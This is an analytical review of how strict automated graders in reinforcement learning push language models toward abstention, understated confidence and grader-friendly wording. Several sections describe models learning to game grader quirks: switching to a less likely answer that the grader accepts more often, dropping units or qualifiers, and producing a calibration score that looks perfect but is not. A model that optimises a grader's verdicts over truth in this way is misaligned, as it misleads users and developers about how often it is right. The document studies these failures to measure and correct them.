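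False rejections can also affect training before reinforcement learning starts. For some of the methods they compared, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 responses to each training question. If none was graded correct, they treated the question as outside the model's knowledge and trained the model to answer "I don't know". A sample that large protects well against random grading errors. If half of a model's answers are true and a grader rejects 90% of those at random, the chance that it rejects all 256 responses is about two in a million. But if the reference answer is written in a form the model never uses, a string matcher will reject every response, and more sampling won't help.

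### The TruthRL experiment

Wei and colleagues ran the only direct comparison of graders found for this kind of training. They used the rewards of +1, 0 and −1 to train Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, each supplied with up to 50 web pages. The prompt told the model to answer "I don't know" if it was uncertain and to put its final answer in a box. In the main experiment, a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, checked each answer against the reference. To compare graders, the researchers replaced this judge with a rule-based grader during training.

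The reported truthfulness score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the hallucination rate, which is the percentage answered incorrectly. Adding the published hallucination rate to the truthfulness score gives the accuracy, and subtracting both the accuracy and the hallucination rate from 100% gives the abstention rate.

| Model | Truthfulness | Hallucination | Accuracy | Abstention |
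|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.3 | 43.5% | 48.8% | 7.7% |
| Trained with the language-model judge | 37.2 | 19.4% | 56.6% | 24.0% |
| Trained with the rule-based grader | −3.6 | 3.6% | About 0% | About 96% |

The accuracy and abstention figures in the last row are calculated from the published scores. Before training, the model answered almost half of the questions correctly. After training with the rule-based grader, it rarely attempted an answer and got almost none of the questions right. Its hallucination rate was the lowest of the three, so a developer looking only at that rate would have thought the training had worked very well.

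The version of the paper published at the International Conference on Machine Learning calls the grader only "a simple rule-based verifier", even in the appendix that reports the comparison. Another version identifies it as string matching and explains that it marked many correct answers wrong because predictions rarely matched the references "in exact string form". This suggests that the grader used exact match, but neither version specifies the normalisation or whether the grader used aliases.

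An example in the appendix makes the explanation plausible. The question asks how many times the singer Lizzo has won the Grammy Award for Album of the Year. The reference is a full sentence saying that she has never won it but has been nominated twice. The model answered 0, which the language-model judge accepted, but this answer shares no word with the reference, so it would fail exact match and get an F1 of 0. The prompt encouraged short answers such as "3 times" and "New York", which could not exactly match any reference written as a sentence. If many CRAG references are like this one, *e* could easily have been above the level at which the model does better by not answering.

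The judge's preferences alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference. Two other language models graded the judge-trained model and gave it truthfulness scores of 35.6 and 39.7, close to the original 37.2. A model that declines 96% of questions also isn't useful, whichever grader is used.

The comparison leaves the cause less certain than the outcome. Wei and colleagues do not report what share of correct answers the rule-based grader rejected, so we can't check whether *e* was above 0.5. A lower *e* may have been enough to cause this, because early in training a model may learn to abstain in general before it learns which questions to skip. The untrained model was right on about 53% of the questions it attempted, so even a modest rejection rate would have pushed the share of its answers that the grader accepted below one half. Abstaining in general would then have earned more reward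 on average than answering.

The two graders may also have differed in how many wrong answers they accepted. A lenient judge raises *a* and encourages answering, so some of the gap could come from the judge's false acceptances rather than the string matcher's false rejections. The comparison also covers only one model on one benchmark, with no repeated runs reported. Reinforcement learning can be unstable, and a different learning rate or random seed might have produced a less complete collapse.

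The result also doesn't show what happens at lower rejection rates. On the many datasets with short references, exact match rejects perhaps 15% to 30% of correct answers from systems that have learned the expected format. At *e* = 0.2, the algebra predicts that the model will wrongly decline only questions it has between a 0.50 and about a 0.63 chance of answering correctly. It is unknown whether real training would produce this limited effect or make the model decline a wider range of questions.

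## Can calibration scores reveal the error?

Calibration scores can't reveal the error if the same strict grader marks both the training answers and the test answers. The model learns to predict that grader's verdicts, and the test compares its confidence with more of those verdicts. A model can therefore get a perfect calibration score and still understate how often it is right. Detecting the gap requires labels from a more accurate source, such as people.

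### A perfect score with a gap of 20 points

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and 800 of its answers are true. The grader rejects a quarter of the true answers and all of the false ones, so it accepts 600. The model has learned to state the probability that the grader will accept each answer. It can't predict which answers the grader will accept, so it gives a confidence of 0.6 every time.

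Every answer has the same stated confidence, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is the gap between that confidence and the accuracy. ECE is |0.6 − 0.6| = 0 when accuracy is computed from the grader's labels, and |0.6 − 0.8| = 0.2 when it is computed from the true labels.

The table adds a second model that gives the same answers but always says 0.8, which is the right figure.

| Model | ECE, grader | ECE, truth | Brier score, grader | Brier score, truth |
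|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Always says 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

A developer who used the grader to choose between the two models would keep the underconfident one, whichever score they looked at. More test questions wouldn't help, because they would only make the estimate of zero more precise.

When the model's confidence matches the grader's acceptance rate and the grader accepts no false answers, the hidden gap is *pe*, the share of all answers that the grader wrongly rejects. In the example, that is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. The gap grows with accuracy, because there are more correct answers to reject. At the same *e*, a model that is right 95% of the time would understate its accuracy by about 24 percentage points.

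Some papers define calibration in terms of the grader's marks. Fan and colleagues call a model calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often the verifier marks its answers correct. This causes little trouble in mathematics and code if the verifier is nearly always right. But under the same definition, the model that always gives a confidence of 0.6 would be perfectly calibrated on trivia graded by exact match.

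A model that always states the same confidence is an extreme case, but real models may come close to it. Fan and colleagues found that even after training with RLCR, written confidences clustered on a handful of values, and right and wrong answers shared those values.

### RLCR's calibration results

RLCR got its best result on a test that used the same grader as its training. On 1,000 HotpotQA questions graded by exact match, Damani and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.03 for RLCR, compared with 0.37 for a model trained only to be correct. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of very roughly 0.03 by chance on a test of this size, so RLCR had little room left to improve against this grader.

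How well the model's confidence matched its true accuracy depends on *e*, which is unknown. An ECE of 0.03 is compatible with both of the hypothetical rejection rates used earlier. At 10%, the model would have understated its accuracy by about 7 points, and at 25% by about 21, give or take 3 points in each case.

The average ECE over six other datasets, none of which used exact match, was 0.21. The results for each dataset don't support the idea that ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.21 because other graders revealed the hidden error. The table includes a second RLCR model, which Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics with numerical answers, where correct answers should rarely be marked wrong.

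| Test | Grader | Accuracy of HotpotQA-trained model | ECE of HotpotQA-trained model | ECE of mathematics-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Exact match | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| TriviaQA | Language model | 60.8% | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| GPQA (science) | Language model | 41.5% | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| MATH-500 | Math-Verify | 45.4% | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Math-Verify | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.12 |
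| CommonsenseQA | Language model | 91.3% | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| SimpleQA | Language model | 12.1% | 0.34 | 0.54 |

The same language-model judge graded four of these tests, and the HotpotQA-trained model's ECE on them ranged from 0.06 to 0.34. Most of that variation must come from something other than the choice of grader.

The calibration errors also run in opposite directions. ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but accuracy limits how much each can contribute. On SimpleQA, the model was right only 12.1% of the time, so underconfidence can account for at most 0.12 of the 0.34 ECE, and the rest must be overconfidence. On CommonsenseQA, it was wrong only 8.7% of the time, so at least 0.21 of the 0.30 ECE must be underconfidence. Training on false rejections could explain underconfidence but not overconfidence.

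Even the underconfidence on CommonsenseQA probably has another cause. The model trained on mathematics had a slightly larger ECE there, 0.34, although exact match played no part in its training. CommonsenseQA is also multiple choice, so there is little uncertainty about how to word an answer. A simpler explanation is that both models carried over confidence levels from their training questions and adjusted them too little for an unfamiliar task. Their stated confidence would then be too low on easy questions and too high on hard ones, which fits the two most extreme rows of the table.

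TriviaQA is the closest to a fair comparison, since it also has short factual answers and the model's accuracy was almost the same as on HotpotQA. The ECE of 0.06 gives no sign of a large hidden error. But the TriviaQA questions came without paragraphs to read, and the judge also makes mistakes. Any overconfidence when answering from memory could have offset the caution the model had learned from exact match.

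The HotpotQA prompt includes a notice that an exact-match score will verify the answer. A model could learn to lower its confidence to allow for strict grading, but only when it sees this notice. Its low confidence on HotpotQA would then predict the grade fairly well, yet still mislead a user who read it as the probability that the answer is true.

Separating these explanations would require grading the same answers with two graders, which Damani and colleagues didn't do. Their results do show that a model can get a good ECE by accident. The model trained only for correctness almost always stated a confidence between 85% and 100%. Its accuracy on CommonsenseQA happened to be about 91%, so its ECE there was 0.09, far better than RLCR's, even though its confidence didn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

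### Errors that vary with wording or length

Researchers therefore often report a second score, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which measures ranking. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means every correct answer ranks above every incorrect one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

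AUROC also depends on the grader. The model in the earlier example states a confidence of 0.855 for answers in a standard form and 0.405 for answers in an unusual form, although 90% of each are true. Its confidence is unrelated to which answers are true, so its real AUROC is 0.5. Under the strict grader used to train it, its AUROC is 0.74 because it has learned to predict which answers that grader rejects. The higher score makes the model appear able to detect its own mistakes.

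Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, work out when this happens. If the grader's errors have nothing to do with the model's confidence, apart from whether the answer is true, they pull every AUROC toward 0.5. Their formula simplifies to

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (*u* + *v* − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

where *u* is the share of accepted answers that are true and *v* is the share of rejected answers that are false. In the example of 1,000 answers, *u* is 1 and *v* is 0.5, so a confidence measure with a true AUROC of 0.8 would score 0.65. Every measure shrinks by the same factor, so comparisons between them remain fair on average.

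This protection disappears if the errors depend on something that also affects confidence. The measured AUROC goes up when the grader tends to reject true answers that the model is unsure about, and goes down when it tends to reject true answers that the model is sure about. Some measures then score higher and others lower for reasons unrelated to whether the answers are true.

Answer length is the main example. One common measure of uncertainty multiplies together the probabilities the model gave each token it wrote. Each probability is below 1, so long answers look more uncertain. ROUGE-L, a common grader, works much like token F1 but counts only shared words that appear in the same order, and it also gives long answers low scores. If a model answers correctly in a long sentence, it gets a high uncertainty score and a low ROUGE-L score, so the two measures agree even though both are wrong.

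Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty measures with seven graders, using four models and four datasets: TriviaQA, NQ-open, SQuAD and SimpleQA. The models had to answer in one brief but complete sentence. Changing only the grader changed which measures ranked highest. The study also included baselines that used only the answer's length. These did well when the grader compared words or overall similarity, and came last when a language model judged the answers.

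To find out which graders to trust, the researchers collected four human ratings for each of 450 answers. The language-model judges agreed with people best. ROUGE-L's agreement depended heavily on the score it required for a correct answer, and the best threshold differed between datasets. Besides length, rare words are another possible link between a model's uncertainty and grading errors. Santilli and colleagues suggest that rare words could both raise the uncertainty and reduce an answer's overlap with the reference, but they don't test this. Of the possible links, this one is closest to the problem of aliases and unusual wording.

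In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) measured how much the grader affects the measured performance of hallucination detectors, which try to flag false answers. They ran six detectors on answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to about 11,600 questions from NQ-open, TriviaQA and SQuAD. They calculated each AUROC twice, grading the answers once with ROUGE-L (a score of at least 0.3 counted as correct) and once with GPT-4o mini. The table gives the NQ-open results for three detectors. Perplexity measures how improbable the model's words were according to the probabilities it assigned them, semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies between repeated answers, and Eigenscore measures how much the model's internal states vary between those answers.

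| Model | Detector | AUROC with ROUGE-L | AUROC with judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Mistral | Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Mistral | Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Llama | Perplexity | 0.709 | 0.700 |
| Llama | Eigenscore | 0.816 | 0.686 |
| Llama | Semantic entropy | 0.778 | 0.742 |

For Mistral, semantic entropy rose from fourth to first among the six detectors when the judge replaced ROUGE-L. The paper says perplexity's score fell by 45.9%, but that is the drop as a share of the lower score. As a share of the original score, it is 31%.

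Grading with the judge lowered AUROC in 28 of the 36 combinations of model, dataset and detector, and raised it in the other 8. On TriviaQA, for example, semantic entropy's AUROC for Llama rose from 0.769 to 0.832. Giving the models five examples of the expected answer format narrowed most of the gaps, presumably because the answers then looked more like the references. Even with the examples, perplexity's average AUROC for Mistral fell from 0.806 to 0.645 under the judge.

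Length again explains part of the difference. Eigenscore correlated with answer length at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. In a separate experiment, Janiak and colleagues repeated sentences in Mistral's answers, which added words but no information. After four repetitions, an AUROC on NQ-open rose from 0.852 to 0.964 under ROUGE-L.

The two studies disagree about how well answer length predicts errors once a better grader is in place. In Janiak and colleagues' data, wrong answers did tend to be longer. With the judge's labels and five examples in the prompt, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, not far below semantic entropy at 0.77 and 0.73. The prompts may explain the disagreement, since Santilli and colleagues always asked for a single sentence, which left less room for length to vary. A link between length and confidence therefore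 does not prove that there is a grading error.

Janiak and colleagues also had three people check 200 of Mistral's answers. Of the answers that ROUGE-L marked wrong, the people agreed that only 40% were wrong. The researchers chose the sample to include many cases where ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed, so this figure is a poor estimate of the rate among ordinary answers.

Neither study trained a model to state its confidence. Most of the measures they tested don't use grades, and correlate with length only because of how they work. Confidence training directly rewards the model for finding any feature that predicts an answer will be marked wrong, so the distortion could be larger there. This is an inference from the scoring rule, not a measured result.

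### Regrading a sample by hand

A modest amount of human grading could expose the error in a trained model:

1. Save the model's answer, its stated confidence and the grader's verdict for a set of new questions.
2. Draw a random sample and have people decide whether each answer is true, without showing them the confidence or the verdict.
3. Calculate ECE and AUROC again with the human labels.
4. Split the true answers into those the grader accepted and those it falsely rejected, and compare the average confidence of the two groups.
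5. Repeat the comparison within groups of similar wording and length, such as bare names, aliases, dates and full sentences.

The table applies steps 3 and 4, which detect different things, to two models in the earlier example, where 90% of answers are true. One model can't predict which true answers the grader will reject and always gives a confidence of 0.63. The other gives higher confidence to answers in the standard form than to answers in the unusual form.

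| Result | Always says 0.63 | Separates the two forms |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, grader | 0 | 0 |
| ECE, human labels | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Average confidence, true and accepted | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Average confidence, true but rejected | 0.63 | 0.44 |

Both models are equally underconfident when scored against human labels. Only a comparison of accepted and rejected answers shows that the second model has learned which wording the grader rejects.

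The two groups could also differ in confidence for reasons other than the grader. One of Damani and colleagues' examples asks for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas. The reference answer is "Lithuanian-born French", and the RLCR model answered "French" with a confidence of 0.4. Exact match rejects this answer, though many people would accept it. But the researchers had removed the paragraphs that contained the answer, and the model was guessing from a list of French and Italian films, so low confidence was appropriate. If models word their answers less conventionally when they are guessing, falsely rejected answers will have lower confidence even if the grader has no effect on confidence. The comparison should therefore also match answers by difficulty, for instance by whether the model had the paragraphs it needed. An even better control would be a model trained on the same questions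 with more accurate grades.

The errors human graders can find also depend on their instructions. Santilli and colleagues told their graders to compare each answer with the reference and not to use their own knowledge or look anything up. Graders following these instructions can accept a paraphrase of the reference, but they can't credit a correct answer that is missing from the reference list or catch a reference that is wrong. A test of hidden underconfidence needs graders who can look answers up, as Kamalloo and colleagues' annotators could.

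The sample can be fairly small. If the grader had rejected 75 of 300 true answers, the difference in average confidence between rejected and accepted answers would have a standard error of about 0.03, assuming that confidence has a standard deviation of 0.25 within each group. This sample would be large enough to detect a gap like that between 0.71 and 0.44, though comparisons within each type of wording would need more answers.

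## Do these graders push models toward short, standard wording?

These graders probably do push models toward short, standard wording when training rewards the answer as well as the confidence. The reward formulas favour whatever wording the grader accepts most often, which in most trivia datasets is a bare name, date or number. Experiments on search agents, which are models that learn to look up answers, fit this prediction. Agents rewarded for exact match gave slightly shorter answers than agents rewarded for token F1, and they less often added extra words around the reference answer. No study appears to have isolated the effect in confidence training, so the evidence there is indirect.

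### How the reward favours some wordings

RLCR's average reward is *a*² when the model states *q* = *a*. Take the earlier example of two wordings that are each 90% likely to be true, where the grader accepts the standard form with probability 0.855 and the unusual form with probability 0.405. The difference in reward is

0.855² − 0.405² = 0.731 − 0.164 = 0.567

A plain correctness reward averages *a*, so the difference between the two forms would be 0.45. RLCR therefore gives the model a stronger incentive to choose the standard form, although both forms are equally likely to be true.

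RLCR doesn't always increase the pressure. It widens the reward gap between two wordings only if their chances of acceptance add up to more than 1, because the difference between two squares is the difference between the numbers times their sum. On a hard question with chances of 0.3 and 0.1, the gap is 0.08 under RLCR and 0.2 under the plain reward.

Training can favor wordings the grader is more likely to accept, even if the model can't tell in advance which those are. At a fixed stated confidence *q*, a wording with probability *a* of being accepted earns an average reward of 2*qa* − *q*². More acceptable wordings therefore earn more, and their advantage grows with the stated confidence. This probably matters most early in training, when models tend to be overconfident. Damani and colleagues measured an accuracy of 39.7% and an ECE of 0.53 for the untrained Qwen model on HotpotQA. If nearly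 all of that error was overconfidence, the model's average confidence was about 0.93, and the advantage of a more acceptable wording was almost twice as large under RLCR as under the plain reward. GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation would cancel much of this difference, but Damani and colleagues removed that step.

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen wordings that the model produces during training. Suppose all 32 responses to a question word the answer in a way that the grader rejects. Under the plain reward, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. Under RLCR, each response scores −*q*², where *q* is its stated confidence, so the least confident responses score highest. Training then lowers the model's confidence but does not push it toward a wording that the grader accepts.

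### When wording decides which answer the model gives

A strict grader can also make a model give a different answer. Suppose a model has narrowed the answer down to two people. The first has a 0.6 chance of being correct, but the name has several spellings, and the grader rejects it 40% of the time when it is correct. The second has a 0.4 chance and a name with one common spelling, which the grader rejects only 5% of the time when it is correct. The grader never accepts a wrong answer.

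| Answer | *p* | *e* | *a* | Average RLCR reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person, usual spelling for the model | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.130 |
| Second person | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.144 |
| First person, spelling that the grader usually accepts | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.325 |

If the model can write the first name only in its usual spelling, it scores higher on average by naming the second person. Doing so on questions like this one would lower its true accuracy from 60% to 40% but raise its measured accuracy from 36% to 38%.

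A different reward formula wouldn't prevent this. Tan and colleagues split a reward into a formula, which sets the score for right and wrong answers, and an evaluator, which determines which answers count as right. They look for formulas under which a model never gains by giving an answer with a lower chance of success. Because success here means acceptance by the evaluator, the strict versions of these formulas, including RLCR's, give a higher expected reward to the answer with a 0.38 chance of acceptance than to the one with 0.36, as does the plain correctness reward.

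The last row of the table suggests that models may rarely switch answers. A model that finds the accepted spelling of the more likely name earns more than twice as much as it would by switching, so it has a reason to switch only if it can't find that spelling, for example because the dataset stores only one of several ways to write a foreign name. No study appears to have measured how often this happens.

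### What each kind of training can change

Besides switching answers, a model can reword the same answer or leave part of it out. Writing "Tim Cook" instead of "Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook" is usually harmless. Dropping a qualification or a unit is riskier. "About 1995" is a weaker claim than "1995", and someone who reads "50" instead of "50 cm" has to guess the unit. If the reference is "1995", "about 1995" scores 0 on exact match and 0.67 on token F1, so leaving out "about" increases the reward under either metric.

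These graders push models toward the form of the reference answers, which means toward short answers only when the references are short. If a dataset stores "50 cm", the grader rewards keeping the unit. If it stores full dates, the grader rewards giving the day and month as well as the year. References in trivia datasets are usually short because the people who built the datasets chose short ones.

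Human quiz competitions are more tolerant of extra detail than exact match and F1 are. *PEDANTS (Precise Evaluations of Diverse Answer Nominee Text for Skinflints)* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) adapts competition rules for grading models. Its rules accept additional information if it doesn't contradict the question or the original answer. In one example, the question is whether a glacier will have more or less blue ice than a frozen lake, and the reference answer is "more". A model could correctly answer "more blue ice", which fails exact match and has an F1 of 0.5. Of the eleven papers from 2022 to 2024 in the PEDANTS survey that involved training question-answering models, ten still evaluated answers with exact match or F1.

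A model can learn to reword its answers, shorten them or switch to others only if training affects the answers. RLCR and SAVOR can cause these changes because they reward both the answer and the confidence. Rewarding Doubt and separate predictors don't train the answer, so a strict grader can lower the confidence attached to an unusual wording but doesn't train the model to avoid it.

Damani and colleagues also used reinforcement learning on a model already trained for correctness, applying a Brier reward only to its analysis and confidence and leaving its answers alone. Its accuracy on HotpotQA barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.0%. This second stage put no further pressure on the wording of answers, but it didn't undo the influence exact match had in the first stage.

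Supervised training can change a model's wording because developers select which responses it copies. Suppose the model uses the two wordings from the earlier example equally often. If developers keep only the accepted answers, as Wang and colleagues did, about 68% of those answers will be in the standard form. A model trained on them will tend to use that form more often, even though developers never used a reward to compare the two.

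### Evidence from search agents

Search agents offer a more direct test because several research groups have trained the same model with different string-based rewards. Many of these studies build on Search-R1 (2025), which rewards only an exact match on the final answer.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled comparison of three rewards for training a Qwen model of 0.8 billion parameters: exact match, token F1, and F1 with a minimum reward of 0.1 for any response in the correct format. The researchers trained three models with each reward, using different random seeds, and tested them on about 51,700 questions from seven datasets.

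They scored the final answers by exact match and by containment. Every exact match also passes containment, so the difference between the two scores is the share of answers that include the reference along with other words. The last column below gives this share as a percentage of the answers that contain the reference, calculated from the published averages.

| Reward used in training | Exact match | Contains the reference | Contains the reference but fails exact match, as a share of all that contain it |
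|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.2% | 14.6% | 37% |
| Exact match | 27.1% | 30.0% | 10% |
| F1 with a minimum reward for format | 30.7% | 35.3% | 13% |
| F1 | 30.5% | 37.0% | 18% |

All three rewards moved the model toward giving only the reference answer, and exact match had the largest effect. Both results are expected from the reward formulas.

The measure misses correct answers worded differently from the reference and counts some wrong answers that contain it. Jayadas and colleagues used no human or model judge, so we can't tell from their results how many of the answers with extra words were correct. The exact-match and F1 models may also have finished different questions. On the four datasets that require several steps of reasoning, the exact-match models failed to complete an answer in 22.8% of attempts, compared with 12.7% for the F1 models. If the exact-match models tended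 to fail on questions that invite longer answers, their share in the last column would fall without any change in how they word a given answer.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured answer length directly in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*. They trained larger Qwen models in a replica of the Search-R1 setup and reported lengths from the first 250 training steps, before the F1 run became unstable. Answers averaged 2.42 units under exact match and 2.85 under F1 (the paper doesn't specify the unit, presumably tokens). Ninety percent of answers were no longer than 3 units under exact match and 4 under F1.

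The difference in answer length between exact-match and F1 training is small, perhaps because the prompt already told the model to answer "without detailed explanations," which left little to cut. Xu and colleagues don't report how long the answers were before training, so the difference could come from exact match shortening them, F1 lengthening them, or both.

Partial credit under F1 gives a model a reason to write longer answers. Suppose two one-word answers each have a 50% chance of being correct. Giving one scores 0.5 on average, while giving both always scores 0.67, because one of the two tokens matches. For one-word answers, adding a second candidate raises the expected score whenever it is more than half as likely as the first. Under exact match, a list of two candidates scores zero. Xu and colleagues don't say whether their longer answers were lists.

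They say that longer answers hurt performance, but their experiments suggest a different main cause. The larger model scored 39.1% on exact match after F1 training and 42.2% after exact-match training. During F1 training, however, it increasingly stopped giving final answers, because a missing answer earned the same zero as a wrong one. Adding small penalties for not searching and not answering raised the F1-trained model's score to 42.9%, slightly above the exact-match model's. Jayadas and colleagues found that exact match was the worst of their three rewards even without such penalties. The two studies' results therefore differ on which reward trains a better model, but exact match produced shorter answers in both.

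*R1-Searcher* reports a similar pattern. Training with exact match led to shorter responses than training with F1, while containment led to long answers with unnecessary text. Response length includes the reasoning and searches, so the difference between exact match and F1 is only weak evidence that the final answers were shorter. The format rules also encouraged brevity by allowing only a short final answer between the answer markers and subtracting 2 points for breaking the format, twice the reward for a perfect F1 score.

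The long answers in *ZeroSearch* don't contradict this, because its original reward was probably a form of containment.

Later search agents keep similar incentives. *DeepResearcher* (2025) uses F1 because its training questions have short references, and says longer answers may need a more sophisticated reward. *SAAS* (2026) also uses F1. It treats an answer as fully correct only when F1 is exactly 1, and adjusts the reward for the number of searches only for those answers, so a true answer with one extra word doesn't get the adjustment.

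Even so, training doesn't teach models to reproduce the reference every time. The Qwen version of *R1-Searcher* was trained with an F1 reward on questions that included some from HotpotQA. When it was tested on HotpotQA, 65.4% of its answers contained the reference, but GPT-4o mini judged 75.0% to be correct. If the judge was right, at least 13% of the correct answers did not contain the reference and so would fail exact match. On three other datasets, the two measures differed by only 1 to 3 points.

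None of these studies compares answer length under a string-based reward with length under a language-model judge. The TruthRL experiment can't provide this comparison because its string-trained model declined nearly every question, leaving few answers to measure.

### Signs of the effect in confidence training

Damani and colleagues don't report how long RLCR's final answers are, but their scores suggest that their models learned to write answers in the required form. They trained three models on HotpotQA, using exact match to grade answers. The table compares exact-match accuracy with average accuracy on six other tests, which used Math-Verify or a language-model judge.

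| Model | HotpotQA, before | HotpotQA, after RLCR | Six other tests, before | Six other tests, after RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 16.4% | 61.3% | 47.8% | 49.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.7% | 62.1% | 53.3% | 56.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 61.1% | 61.8% | 62.8% | 65.6% |

On HotpotQA, the models began 45 points apart and ended within 1 point of each other, while on the other tests they stayed about 15 points apart. OLMo-2 can answer almost half the questions on the other tests, so it probably knew more than its initial HotpotQA score of 16.4% suggests. Part of its gain on HotpotQA therefore probably came from wording its answers as exact match requires. Training with the correctness reward alone produced almost the same HotpotQA scores, so the effect doesn't depend on the confidence part of the reward.

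We can't tell from these scores how much of the gain came from wording. The models also learned in training to find answers among distracting paragraphs, which would help less on the other tests. The HotpotQA prompt included an instruction not to write sentences in the answer field, so the models may simply have learned to follow it.

One of their examples does show a difference in style. Asked who won an oceanography award in 2018, the untrained Qwen model wrote a complete sentence in the answer field, while the models trained with RLCR and with the correctness reward each gave only a name. All three answers were wrong. The untrained model also had a simpler prompt, which could explain the difference.

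The clearest sign that training can distort the answer field comes from a model trained on mathematics. Damani and colleagues first trained one version of RLCR to imitate 500 worked examples with analyses of uncertainty, then trained it on math problems with numerical answers. When they tested it on general knowledge and science questions, the model often found the right answer in its reasoning but put an apparently random number in the answer field.

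The version with the imitation stage averaged 43.8% accuracy on these questions, compared with 50.9% for the version without it. Instructing it not to write arbitrary numbers when a question didn't involve mathematics raised its score to 49.8%. The model had evidently learned the usual form of its training answers so strongly that it sometimes used that form instead of the answer it had just worked out. Math-Verify graded the training answers, so string matching did not cause this. Damani and colleagues saw the problem only in the version with the imitation stage, which suggests the reward alone was not enough to produce it.

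### The case for short answers

Preferring short answers is often reasonable. Someone who asks when a film came out usually wants a year, and a program that stores the answer in a database may be unable to use anything else. Extra words can also introduce errors. The rules that Li and colleagues adapted from quiz competitions accept correct detail but reject answers with irrelevant or inaccurate descriptions.

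A short answer field doesn't force the whole response to be short. RLCR's responses grew gradually longer during training as the model wrote more about its uncertainty. In Damani and colleagues' tests on HotpotQA, they averaged 249 tokens, versus 92 for the model trained only for correctness. In the example about Jacques Sernas, the answer field contained only "French", but the model wrote in its analysis that he might be Italian or have mixed nationality. An application that showed only the answer and the confidence would hide that qualification.

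The stated confidence can also replace hedging words. "French" with a confidence of 0.4 is at least as informative as "probably French". But a single probability can't replace a unit, a date range or a condition such as "as of 2018", because these specify what the answer claims rather than how likely it is to be true.

Standard wording can reduce the underconfidence that strict grading causes. In the example with two wordings, a model that uses each half the time has 63% of its answers accepted on average, although 90% are correct. If it learns to use only the standard wording, 85.5% are accepted, and its trained confidence is 4.5 points too low instead of 27. This benefit may not hold when a user asks for full sentences. No one appears to have tested whether a model trained this way becomes less confident when it has to word the same answer differently.

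Whether the change is harmless also depends on the quality of the references. Training with the outdated alias list for Sun Life Stadium would reward a model for using one of the old names, even if it could produce the current one.

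## Do LLM judges solve the problem, and what errors do they add?

LLM judges, which are language models asked whether an answer is correct, accept many correct answers that string matching rejects because of their wording. They also accept more wrong answers than exact match does, and training a model on those verdicts makes it overconfident. The best judges seem to make few mistakes on questions with a single clear answer. Questions with several right answers are harder to grade because comparing an answer with the reference isn't enough to tell whether it's correct.

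### Classifiers and quiz rules

Before LLM judges, small classifiers trained on human judgements graded answers by meaning. BEM, short for BERT matching, is a version of Google's small language model BERT that Bulian and colleagues trained on 9,090 of their human ratings. It reads the question, the reference and the answer, and predicts whether a person would accept the answer in place of the reference. On test answers that had failed exact match, it agreed with the raters 89.7% of the time, compared with 76% for F1. Two raters judging the same answer agreed about 92% of the time, so BEM had little room to improve on this data.

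BEM did less well elsewhere. On 300 unmatched answers from NQ-open, it agreed with the researchers' own judgement 87% of the time. When Li and colleagues tried it on 1,688 answers to ROPES questions, agreement with human graders fell to 58%, while F1 with a threshold of 0.5 reached 96%. BEM treated "more" and "less" as the same answer, and "Wednesday" and "Thursday" too, because the model represents such words similarly. It also tends to accept answers that are more specific than the reference, so an invented middle name or exact date could pass.

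PEDANTS, the grader that Li and colleagues built from the rules of human quiz competitions, adjusts its strictness to the question. One classifier predicts the question type, such as "who" or "when", and another predicts which of seven rules applies. A third combines these predictions with the wording of the question and answers and with F1, precision and recall. "Joseph Biden" graded against "Joe Biden" and "2021" graded against "Jan 20, 2021" both have an F1 of 0.5. Under the quiz rules, the name is correct because it is a well-known alias, but the date is wrong because it is less exact than the reference.

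GPT-4, prompted with the same rules as PEDANTS, agreed with people 93% to 97% of the time on answers from three models to NQ-open and HotpotQA questions. PEDANTS agreed with people 84% to 93% of the time, and exact match 77% to 89%. PEDANTS was weakest on numbers and dates, and often failed to recognise that "02/2018" and "Feb, 2018" are the same date.

Some of the remaining disagreement comes from differences between human graders. Two annotators judged 6,626 of this study's answers and disagreed on 12% of them. Many graders would also accept "2021" in the example above.

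### The SimpleQA prompts

An LLM can be used as a judge with only a prompt. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced an influential one for OpenAI's SimpleQA questions. The prompt contains the question, the reference, the answer, grading rules and worked examples, and the judge grades the answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Under the rules, the judge should ignore word order and small typing errors in names, and accept answers that omit details that are obvious from the question. For example, if the question asks for a city and the reference is "San Francisco, California", "San Francisco" is enough.

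The wording of the questions also makes answers easier for the judge to grade. Question writers had to ask "what year" or "what date" instead of "when", and "which city" instead of "where", which avoids many disputes about how specific an answer must be.

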